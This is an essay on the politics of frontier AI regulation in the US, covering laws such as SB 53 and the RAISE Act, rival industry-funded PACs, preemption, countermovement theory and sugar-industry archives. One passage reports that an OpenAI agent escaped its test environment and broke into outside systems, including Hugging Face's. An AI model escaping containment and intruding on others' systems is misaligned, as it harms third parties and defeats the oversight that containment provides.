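# Countermovements and Industry-Funded Advocacy in the Politics of Frontier AI Regulation

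## The dispute over frontier AI rules and the groups involved

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX), and since about 2023 lawmakers have argued over what the law should require of these companies. Advocacy groups that want binding safety rules have won several laws, mostly in US states. Some of the companies, and more of their investors, have spent heavily to stop such rules, soften them or shift the decision from the states to the federal government. Sociologists use "countermovement" to mean organized, sustained opposition that arises in response to another movement and contests its aims. It is unclear whether the term fits here, because the opposition consists largely of firms and their funders rather than aggrieved citizens, and AI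 companies disagree among themselves about what they want.

### What the rules require of developers

Most US rules so far rely on disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the country's first frontier AI safety law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The law bars retaliation against employees who warn of a serious danger, and the attorney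 general can seek civil penalties. Developers choose their own safety measures and do not need official approval to release a model. The final law omits the yearly outside audits that an earlier draft would have required from 2030.

The reason for starting with disclosure is what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma. Legislating early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Requiring companies to publish what they do, and letting officials check it, produces evidence on which firmer rules could later be based. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

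The proposals before Congress go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, none of which had become law as of early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would add licensing, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations and set no binding federal safety standards.

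On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### The movement for regulation

Two events in 2026 made it easier to persuade politicians that AI needed rules. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House had until then spent months dismissing the national security risks and trying to override state safety laws. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its closed test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform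 Hugging Face. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI announced that its agent was responsible.

On 16 September, twenty organizations cited that summer's incidents in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to," and asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further.

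The twenty signatories of the September letter include groups that work mainly on AI risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and consumer and good-government groups with much older agendas, such as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause. The Institute for Family Studies also signed. The California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis lists two of the twenty, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as sponsors of the bill. Team Human, a campaign that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*, goes further than the letter by demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, which someone could oppose while supporting everything in the letter.

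### A divided industry

The best-known opponent of strict rules is Leading the Future, a network of political committees and a nonprofit that launched in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity have also given. In a statement, its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, described "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and called their own side "the counterforce" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). This resembles a sociologist's description of a countermovement, although fundraisers use similar language for many causes.

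The opposing network, Public First, favors stronger safeguards. Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm in February 2026. Meta funds super PACs in Texas and California, and Google and Meta jointly fund another that works on California legislative races, according to NPR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), carried by WYSU. Molly White, an independent researcher whom NPR interviewed, thinks the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." Trade associations are also involved, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which wants a single national standard.

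Both networks tell reporters that they want some guardrails, so it is at least too simple to describe the dispute as one between supporters and opponents of regulation. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had helped lead the RAISE Act, largely because he had pushed for a stronger version. After Governor Kathy Hochul secured weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties, the network supported the final law but continued to oppose Bores. On the other side, Brad Carson, who heads Public First's nonprofit, told CNBC that federal law could properly displace state law if Congress produced a comprehensive approach.

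OpenAI's position has changed over time. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the company once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. By 2025 it supported a ten-year ban on state AI rules. In December 2026 Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for standards to keep people in control of AI, as Hashim and colleagues reported, while Brockman remained one of Leading the Future's largest donors. The camps also don't always divide the same way on particular bills. When a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft federal framework in June 2026, groups representing industry, civil society and labor all found reasons to oppose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

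### Preemption

That draft, the Great American AI Act, ran into trouble over preemption, the issue that divides the two networks most. Preemption means a higher level of government overriding the laws of a lower one. States do this as well as the federal government. California's SB 53, for example, overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Much depends on what federal rules, if any, replace the state laws that Congress blocks. The ten-year ban on state AI rules that the House passed in 2025, and the Senate struck out, would have set no federal safety rules for frontier models. The June draft offered federal rules in return for a three-year suspension of state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Bullock judged it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought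 it would do net harm as written, because it overrode too much state law. The September letter proposes a third design, in which federal law sets minimum requirements that states may exceed. All three December bills would leave stronger state laws in force. Republican leaders have wanted federal law to override them, but Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*.

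### The opponents' case

Opponents of state rules complain most often that the rules conflict with one another. An early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, made the argument more carefully at a panel that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict collection of the personal information needed to do so. States may also define AI products differently, so a developer cannot tell which rules apply.

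These are real difficulties, but Schruers's clearest example comes from online safety law rather than frontier AI law. The difference between New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline is a milder problem, since a company that meets the shorter one will generally meet the longer one. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied on the same panel that Congress could match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct contradictions. The third panelist, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, called three years "a lifetime in AI" and objected to freezing state law even for that long.

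Another concern is the effect on small developers. Schruers argued that inconsistent rules weigh most on smaller businesses, some of which may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. Many proposals apply to any model above some technical threshold. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that the frontier moves so quickly that a threshold that catches only the largest companies today will catch much smaller ones in a few years, and those may be unable to comply. Ball still supports governing frontier AI, on the grounds that new and dangerous capabilities will probably appear there first and that few enough firms work there for the law to keep track of them. Ball would regulate the firm instead of the model, and would let developers opt in to oversight by government-licensed private bodies in exchange for protection from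 lawsuits over what users do with their models. SB 53 partly addresses the concern about small developers by placing its heaviest duties only on large ones.

Competition with China is a major political argument against frontier AI rules. At its launch, Leading the Future promised to fight policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority," or that would hold back innovation or the spread of AI's benefits, according to a press release quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Its donors say they want to keep the United States from losing the AI race, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The strength of this argument depends on how much a given rule slows developers down. Requiring a license before release could delay a model for as long as the review takes. Requiring a company to publish a safety framework seems much less likely to give China the lead.

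The last argument is that the evidence of harm is too weak to justify binding rules. Moffatt and Vlasto put it bluntly, as an accusation, promising to "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups," according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Schruers made a more careful version of the argument about remedies, saying that lawmakers need to define what an audit would measure, and against what standard, before they require audits. The Hugging Face intrusion greatly weakened the claim that frontier risks are speculative, but did much less to weaken the claim that nobody yet knows which safeguards work.

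### How political money moves

US law offers several vehicles for these arguments, and they differ in how much the public can see.

| Form | What it may do | What it must disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered lobbying | Pay people to press officials on bills and rules | Quarterly spending and the issues lobbied on, but not which side the client took |
| Trade association | Lobby and advertise in the name of many member companies | Its own lobbying, but not what each member pays |
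| Super PAC | Raise and spend without limit on elections, but not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them | Its donors and its spending |
| Nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code | Lobby, run issue advertisements and spend on elections, if politics is not its main activity | Some of its spending, but generally not its donors |

Both networks combine super PACs with nonprofits. Leading the Future funds two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones, and runs a nonprofit, Build American AI. Public First has its own super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action. Journalists often call such nonprofits "dark money" groups. When one gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filings name the nonprofit but not its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Public First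 Action passed along at least $5.5 million this way, and describes this as ironic for a group that campaigns for transparency from AI companies. Super PAC filings can also obscure spending. In May 2026, the watchdog Campaign Legal Center, in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, accused Think Big and American Mission of hiding what they buy by paying through shell companies.

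A front group presents itself as independent while hiding or playing down the sponsor whose interest it serves. Undisclosed donors alone do not make a group a front, and it is widely known whose side Build American AI is on. Companies also lobby openly, as OpenAI did when it reported spending $1.02 million under its own name for the first quarter of 2026. The nearest example of a front group is still an allegation. QuitGPT, a boycott campaign against OpenAI, asserts in *Bleeding the Future* that Leading the Future funded Acutus, a news site on which AI systems pose as human reporters. If that is right, Acutus readers mistook a sponsor's message for journalism.

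Astroturfing means making paid advocacy look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. QuitGPT also alleges that the network paid TikTok influencers to spread fear of an AI race with China. This would be astroturfing if the videos passed for the influencers' unprompted opinions, but not if they were clearly labeled as advertisements. QuitGPT is a committed opponent of Leading the Future, so its allegations alone are not enough to settle either case.

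Critics of this spending fear regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped or blocked to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Campaign Legal Center's longer study, *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), counts more than $180 million given to political groups ahead of the 2026 elections by AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, and argues that this money drowns out everyone else. Support for regulation can draw the same charge, since a large developer may welcome costly rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. Ball's point about thresholds shows how rules could have this effect even if nobody intended it. Proving capture requires showing that a company lobbied and got what it wanted, and also that the result was worse for the public, which the two sides dispute.

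### Timeline

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) supplies the December 2025 entry.

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Goodwin |
| July 2025 | The Senate strikes out the ten-year ban on state AI rules | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Goodwin |
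| December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act, a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws | Axios |
| February 2026 | Anthropic announces its $20 million gift to Public First Action | NPR |
| 29 September 2026 | Six AI companies sign the White House accord | Mascellino |
| November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Klaassen, Klonick and Smith |

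## What countermovement theory says and whether it fits companies

Whether the opponents of frontier AI rules count as a countermovement matters in practice because countermovements, as sociologists describe them, are harder to satisfy than companies. A company that lobbies against a bill can usually name an amendment it would accept. Countermovements grow as the other side wins, follow it from one part of government to another, and attract people who have no money at stake.

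### How movements provoke opposition

Tahi Mottl's *The Analysis of Countermovements* (1980), one of the founding texts, defined a countermovement as a conscious, organized attempt to resist or reverse social change. Mottl had in mind the white campaign against school desegregation in Boston. Zald (1979), in *Macro Issues in the Theory of Social Movements*, was more interested in how movements and countermovements affect each other. Zald noted that opposition to abortion was an old belief with firm institutional backing, but it became an active countermovement only after the abortion rights movement began to win. A countermovement can therefore form around an existing cause when the original movement gives people a reason to organize.

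Zald thought that a movement gives its opponents two reasons to mobilize. They become more likely to lose something they value if they do nothing, and they have something definite to fight. A bill with a hearing date, for example, is a much easier target than a general worry about technology. In *Movement and Countermovement Interaction* (1987), Zald and Bert Useem extended this account, arguing that each side mobilizes and demobilizes partly in response to the other and tries to make it harder for the other to act. But Zald had already warned against assuming that this escalation would continue indefinitely, because a strong opponent sometimes drives people to despair instead of action.

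The version that matters most here is David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg's *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996). Their definition, which Brulle and Aronczyk (2019), in *Environmental Countermovements*, quote, covers "networks of individuals and organizations" that care about many of the same things as the movement they oppose, make competing claims on the state, and compete for the attention of the media and the public. Meyer and Staggenborg expected a countermovement to arise under three conditions:

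- The movement shows signs of success.
- Its goals threaten the interests of some population.
- Political allies are available to the opposition.

Allies are one example of what sociologists call political opportunity, the features of a political setting that make organizing more likely to succeed. Each side's moves alter that setting for the other. In Zald's account, a movement that wins either captures officials or changes the premises on which they decide. The opposition then has less official help, less legitimacy with the government and a different set of targets. In *Protest and Political Opportunities*, a later review of this research, Meyer (2004) repeated a warning that the concept could become "a sponge" that soaks up everything around a movement. The danger is real because anyone looking back on a campaign can nearly always find a friendly official.

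A side that loses in one venue can often try again in another. Zald compared the two sides to nations at war, each stronger on some battlefields than on others, and observed that a victory in one place moves the fighting to another. After the abortion rights side won in the Supreme Court, its opponents contested the use of federal funds. Zald also listed the limits of the comparison: neither side is a single army, some movements use only persuasion, and the government can act as a referee. Still, the comparison helps explain why such conflicts last so long in the United States, where courts, agencies, Congress and fifty state legislatures all offer the loser another chance. Federal preemption of state AI rules would be an unusual move in this setting because it would close the fifty state venues to the movement for regulation.

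Two studies have tested parts of this account. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* looked at Senate voting in the 2010 midterms and found that Democratic voting increased most in counties with many rallies by the Tea Party, a conservative movement. This is consistent with the idea that a visible threat brings out the other side's voters, although counties with many rallies may differ from the rest in other ways. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* compared 26 US gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew public attention, but the gun rights groups, which had more stable revenue, sustained their growth for longer. That stability made them much less dependent on attention-grabbing moments.

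### Whether companies can be part of a movement

Little of this sounds like a corporation. Freeman (1979), in *Model for Analyzing the Strategic Options of Social Movement Organizations*, treated people as the main resource of movements, whereas interest groups rely on money and staff, and noted that most movements have no hierarchy that can give orders. Zald saw the same contrast in the nuclear power dispute. Opponents of nuclear power could march on Washington, while he found it hard to imagine its supporters marching anywhere. The supporters had far more technical expertise but resembled a pressure group with one or two leading trade associations. Leading the Future, with its professional staff and a few very large donors, looks much more like the nuclear industry than like the industry's opponents.

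Companies don't march partly because they don't need to. Meyer reports that the political scientist Peter Eisinger and the sociologist Charles Tilly both found protest to be most common among groups with some access to government, but not much. Groups with no access cannot organize safely, and groups with plenty have easier ways to get what they want. A company whose executives can meet the governor has plenty, so it should start to behave like a movement only when its usual access stops working. Useem and Zald's *From Pressure Group to Social Movement* (1982) traces such a change in the nuclear industry, which took up public campaigning with its supporters as the antinuclear movement gained ground. On that view, the same companies can act as an interest group at one time and a movement at another.

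The best evidence that corporate opposition can become a countermovement comes from US climate politics. Countermovement theory has long included economic interests. Brulle and Aronczyk cite a 1986 article in which the sociologist Richard Gale wrote that countermovements typically represent interests that the new movement directly challenges. In *Denialism*, Brulle (2020) describes the usual sequence, in which a movement starts to influence policy and the leaders of the threatened interests respond by trying to mobilize people who share their economic position or ideology.

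The climate countermovement could draw on people who already had an ideological motive. Ranchers and miners in the western states had fought federal control of public land since the 1970s. Their campaign, known from the late 1980s as the Wise Use movement, grew from an estimated 200 member groups in 1988 to more than 1,500 in 1995. Several of its national organizations joined industry coalitions against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. Conservative think tanks also argued that climate policy threatened economic liberty. According to Brulle and Aronczyk, these think tanks were involved in 92% of the skeptical books published between 1972 and 2005.

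In *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (2000), Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap analyzed 224 documents that 14 conservative think tanks circulated between 1990 and 1997. They found three recurring claims: the evidence for global warming was weak, warming might be beneficial, and the proposed policies would do more harm than good. *Defeating Kyoto* (2003) showed that skeptics with ties to the think tanks became much more prominent in congressional hearings after Republicans won Congress in 1994. This is good evidence that allies matter, because the skeptics and their arguments predated the election.

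Robert Brulle's *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014) examined 91 organizations that opposed climate action and traced $558 million in grants to them from 140 foundations between 2003 and 2010. The organizations' combined income averaged a little over $900 million a year. Most of them worked on many other subjects, and their accounts don't show how much they spent on climate, though people often mistake the total for climate spending. Brulle also found that money became harder to trace over the period, as more of it passed through intermediaries that conceal the original donor. His *Networks of Opposition* (2021) counted roughly 2,000 organizations that joined at least one of 12 coalitions against climate action between 1989 and 2015. Only 179 belonged to more than one, and coal companies and electric utilities were especially prominent.

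Justin Farrell's *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change* (2016) used software to analyze 40,785 texts that 164 organizations produced between 1993 and 2013. Organizations with funding from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations were more likely to publish polarizing material, and their themes changed over time in ways that other organizations' themes did not. It's hard to tell whether the funding changed what the organizations wrote or the donors picked organizations that already wrote that way.

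These studies establish that corporate money, foundations and ideological activists formed a lasting network. They are weaker evidence for the theory of why such networks arise, because the researchers chose organizations that already opposed climate action and did not compare them with threatened industries that stayed quiet. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions* tracks such organizations around the world from 1990 to 2018 and argues that they form in reaction to state policy in particular, because enforceable rules raise costs, disrupt settled ways of life and give opponents a clear target.

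Some of this carries over to AI. Technology investors have an ideology of their own, which Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, set out in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares current calls for more evidence with the campaigns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies ran to create doubt. It examines one article that urged caution about far-reaching regulation and reports that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed for-profit industry affiliations.

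The differences seem more important, though. Oil companies studied climate change for decades while helping to fund efforts to make the public doubt it, whereas several AI companies publicize the dangers of AI themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how Anthropic's leaders warn of severe national security risks within two to three years while also arguing that a pause in US development would hand power to hostile states. AI companies also have no single ideological base to join. Conservatives are divided over preemption, as the Institute for Family Studies and the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia show, while conservative think tanks largely agreed about climate policy.

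Companies have long paid for grassroots campaigns, which fall between a movement and a lobbying operation. Brulle and Aronczyk trace the practice to Campaigns, Inc., a consulting firm founded in 1933, and describe how the public relations executive E. Bruce Harrison assembled contractors, corporations and labor unions in the 1970s into a coalition "opposed to some types of environmental control." Edward Walker's *Grassroots for Hire* (2014) is the main study of the consultants who run such campaigns. By Walker's count, about 40% of the Fortune 500 appeared on their client lists. The consultants mostly recruit real people who are already politically active and make it easy for them to write or call officials. Walker therefore resists treating all of these campaigns as fake. The participants may believe what they say, although the client chose which opinions to bring to officials' attention.

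The term therefore has a fairly narrow use in AI politics. A single company lobbying on a bill is an interest group, and calling it a countermovement adds nothing. The term is more useful for the whole network of investors, super PACs, trade associations and sympathetic writers, if that network proves able to continue without its largest donors.

### What other theories lead one to expect

Economists have simpler explanations for why companies oppose rules, and these don't require a movement for the companies to react to. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) starts from the free-rider problem. If everyone benefits from a policy whether or not they helped to win it, each person has a reason to let others do the work. The problem is worst in large groups, where each member's share of the benefit is tiny. A handful of companies facing a cost of millions each will organize easily,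 while millions of citizens who each gain a little safety mostly won't. This explains Leading the Future well. It is a weaker explanation for the laws that the movement for regulation has won, unless we add that a few large donors, and later Anthropic, paid costs that ordinary citizens would not.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can give companies benefits such as subsidies or barriers against new competitors, and politicians need the votes and money that an industry can supply. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies this idea to AI and suggests that letting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google significantly influence policy can count as regulatory capture. That use of the term is too broad, because companies influence nearly every rule that governs them,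 including rules that serve the public well.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why a rule can have both moral and commercial backers. Baptists supported laws against Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because legal sellers had to close for the day. The Baptists supplied the public argument, so politicians could take the bootleggers' side without saying so. Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) casts people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and executives who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers. The theory now offers an obvious reading of Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, but that reading requires a rule that burdens rivals more than Anthropic. A duty to publish a safety framework does little of that, because it falls on all the large developers alike.

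These accounts overlap because a threatened company has reason to act under all of them. They differ more in what they predict companies will want and when they predict companies will stop.

| Theory | What companies should seek | What should happen once the largest companies accept a law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olson on concentrated interests | Relief from costs that fall on a few firms | Spending falls, because less is at stake |
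| Stigler on capture | Rules that protect established firms | The firms defend the law and work to influence the regulator |
| Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists | Strict rules that hurt competitors more | Moral campaigners and the firms that benefit defend the law together |
| Countermovement theory | Defeat or containment of the movement | Opponents keep fighting the movement's leaders and its next demands |

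### The three conditions in AI politics, 2023 to 2026

The movement showed early signs of success, if publicity counts. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and thousands of others, calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes that no pause followed but that the letter spurred discussion of regulation and safety audits. In May, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing powerful models. Andreessen's essay criticizing the movement appeared in June, within about three months of the movement's first big burst of attention.

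Organized money took longer to appear, and its timing is more ambiguous. The proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI rules passed the House in May 2025, when the movement for regulation was doing rather badly. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the previous September, and President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January. If the many AI bills then pending in the states count as a sign of success, the condition holds almost all the time and explains very little.

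Later events fit the theory better. The Senate struck out the ban in July 2025, Leading the Future launched in August, and Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December. Opponents of regulation lost in Congress, and the fight moved to elections and the executive branch, as Zald would have expected. But there is a more mundane explanation for the super PACs. Andreessen Horowitz had already helped fund Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in the 2024 elections, and Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, had worked for it. The donors may simply be reusing a method they think worked, and August of the year before an election is a natural time to start.

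Many companies have seen AI regulation as a threat to their interests. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes an open letter in which more than 160 executives, from companies such as Siemens, Carrefour, Renault and Airbus, warned European legislators that the EU's AI Act could bring heavy compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Most of those companies use AI rather than build frontier models, so the perceived threat extended well beyond developers.

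Interests don't predict who takes which side. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products and would face nearly the same duties, yet money from Anthropic and from OpenAI's president supports opposing networks. Investors may differ from developers because they own stakes in many young companies, any of which could one day cross a legal threshold. That would explain Andreessen Horowitz's position, but not the split between the two developers. Meyer and Staggenborg's condition explains why opposition exists but not who joins it.

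The availability of allies best matches the timing. In 2023 and 2024 the White House favored some federal oversight. From January 2025 the opponents had a president on their side and a Republican Congress, and within six months they had attempted the most ambitious preemption measure so far. McCright and Dunlap's finding about the 1994 elections is a close parallel. Companies also worked to earn this support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how, beyond their formal policy submissions, they increasingly presented themselves as essential to national security. That gave officials a reason to see the companies' success as the country's own.

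Those allies became less dependable in 2026, when the White House changed its tone after Mythos and Republicans then lost both chambers of Congress. If political allies matter as much as the earlier record suggests, the opponents' behavior should change noticeably in 2027.

### Predictions that later evidence could contradict

Countermovement theory is loose enough to fit many histories after the fact, so the claims below are specific enough to be proven wrong. Their cutoffs are judgment calls because none of the founding texts gives numbers.

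1. **Opposition money follows the movement's advances.** Through 2028, industry-funded groups that oppose frontier AI rules should direct most of their new state-level spending to states where such a bill has passed at least one chamber in the previous twelve months. If the money goes just as readily to states without a bill, or only follows the election calendar, signs of success are not what drives it.

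2. **Opponents who lose in one venue open another.** With Congress under Democratic control, the opponents should put more effort in 2027 than in 2026 into lawsuits against state laws, presidential action or lobbying in state capitals. The prediction fails if they keep the same focus on Congress, or if they cut back everywhere.

3. **Opposition continues after the largest companies accept a law.** Countermovement theory and capture theory differ here. Suppose that Congress or a large state passes a frontier AI law that OpenAI, Google and Meta publicly accept. Under capture theory, the companies and their investors should spend the next two years defending the law and cultivating the regulator, and should lose interest in the legislators who wrote it. Under countermovement theory, the funders should go on spending against those legislators and against the movement's next bill, even where the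 existing law protects their position. New York offers a hint in favor of countermovement theory, because Leading the Future supported the final RAISE Act and still opposed Alex Bores. But it is a single case, and the network may only have wanted to frighten other legislators, which would also suit an industry bent on capture.

4. **People without a financial stake join the opposition.** If the opposition is becoming a movement of the kind that formed around climate policy, donors with no substantial AI investments should supply at least a quarter of its disclosed money by the end of 2028. A share near zero would mean that it is still a pressure group.

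5. **Stable funding outlasts public attention.** The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face should have helped groups on both sides to grow. By the end of 2027, groups with steady corporate or large-donor funding should have kept more of that growth than groups that depend on small donations and news coverage, whichever side they are on. The gun policy findings would not carry over to AI if the attention-dependent groups held up equally well.

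## What internal documents show about sugar and chemical companies

Countermovement theory and its rivals all make claims about motive, but a company's public conduct is poor evidence of motive. A firm that opposes a rule may fear the cost, doubt the science behind the rule, or know something damaging about its own product. Researchers can sometimes distinguish these reasons by reading documents that executives wrote for each other. They have studied such documents closely for sugar and chemical companies, and the results are a useful check on inferences about AI companies, which rest on much thinner evidence.

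### How researchers obtain and read company papers

Most of the documents come from lawsuits. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and a settlement may then require the company to make them public. The Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) grew out of the tobacco industry's 1998 settlement and now holds about 150 million pages, according to *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026). *Combining Social Science and Environmental Health Research for Community Engagement* describes how the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner started another collection, ToxicDocs, with documents they received while working on litigation. Leaks are rarer. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed thousands of pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a UCSF researcher who later worked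 on the sugar studies. Other documents reach university archives more or less by accident, in the correspondence left by scientists who once advised an industry.

Researchers usually search for a few names and terms, follow those to further documents, and put what they find in chronological order. They check the result against government reports and other published records, and interview any of the people involved who are still alive. Some list known industry tactics in advance and read every document for examples.

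Akselrad and Proctor call collections of documents from lawsuits "adversarial archives" because companies gave them up under pressure or by court order. Employees who expect a lawsuit may write memos that would look good in court, so an embarrassing memo is generally better evidence than a reassuring one. Plaintiffs' lawyers also request documents that will help their case, so these collections overrepresent misconduct.

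### Sugar and tooth decay

The sugar studies began in 2010, when Cristin Kearns, a dentist turned researcher, found through a Google search that the University of Illinois held the papers of the chemist Roger Adams. Adams had advised the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry trade group, from 1959 until 1971, and his files contained 319 documents (1,551 pages) about the foundation and its successor. In *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) used these documents to trace the industry's dealings with the National Institute of Dental Research, a federal agency that began planning in 1966 to eradicate tooth decay within a decade.

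In its 1950 annual report, the foundation acknowledged evidence that sugar played a part in tooth decay and gave its goal as controlling decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake." Between 1967 and 1970 the foundation put $12,000 into Project 269, an attempt to develop a vaccine against decay and an enzyme that would break up dental plaque. Chocolate and confectionery companies supplied most of the project's budget of $120,000 a year. By then government scientists had tried a vaccine in hamsters, and it had failed.

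In October 1969 the trade group convened its own panel on tooth decay. Eight of the nine members of the government's steering committee sat on it. The ninth, Robert Fitzgerald, had done research that identified sucrose, or table sugar, as especially harmful. Later that year the trade group sent the government a report on research priorities, and in 1971 the government published its first call for research proposals. Kearns and her coauthors compared the two documents line by line and found that the government had copied or closely paraphrased 78% of the trade group's report. This material made up 110 of the 274 lines (40%) in which the government set out its priorities.

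The copying is hard to dispute, but it's less clear that the industry changed government policy. In September 1969, before the trade group submitted its report, a senior scientist at the dental institute told one of the group's meetings that eliminating sucrose was "not practical as a public health measure." The institute had also been doing its own research on the enzymes and the vaccine. And because the trade group's panel consisted largely of the government's own advisers, its report may partly have repeated opinions they already held.

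An omission from the government's 1971 call for proposals is better evidence of influence. In March 1970 the government's advisers discussed a standard test that would rank foods by how much decay they caused, and nobody at the meeting argued against developing one. The trade group's own panel had recommended studying the question, but its report to the government did not make such a test a priority, and neither did the call for proposals. In 1978 regulators proposed limits on advertising decay-causing foods to children. The proposal failed partly because there was no accepted test, although lobbying was also a major reason. But the documents don't record who dropped the test or why, and Kearns and her coauthors could not interview the people who would have known.

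### Sugar and heart disease

Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz (2016) also drew on the Adams papers for a more famous study, *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*. They described how the Sugar Research Foundation sponsored a review of heart disease research by three Harvard nutritionists, Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare. The foundation commissioned the review after a burst of news coverage in 1965 about sugar and heart disease, and paid $6,500 (about $49,000 in 2016 dollars). It set the review's objective, supplied articles to include and received drafts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967 without mentioning the foundation.

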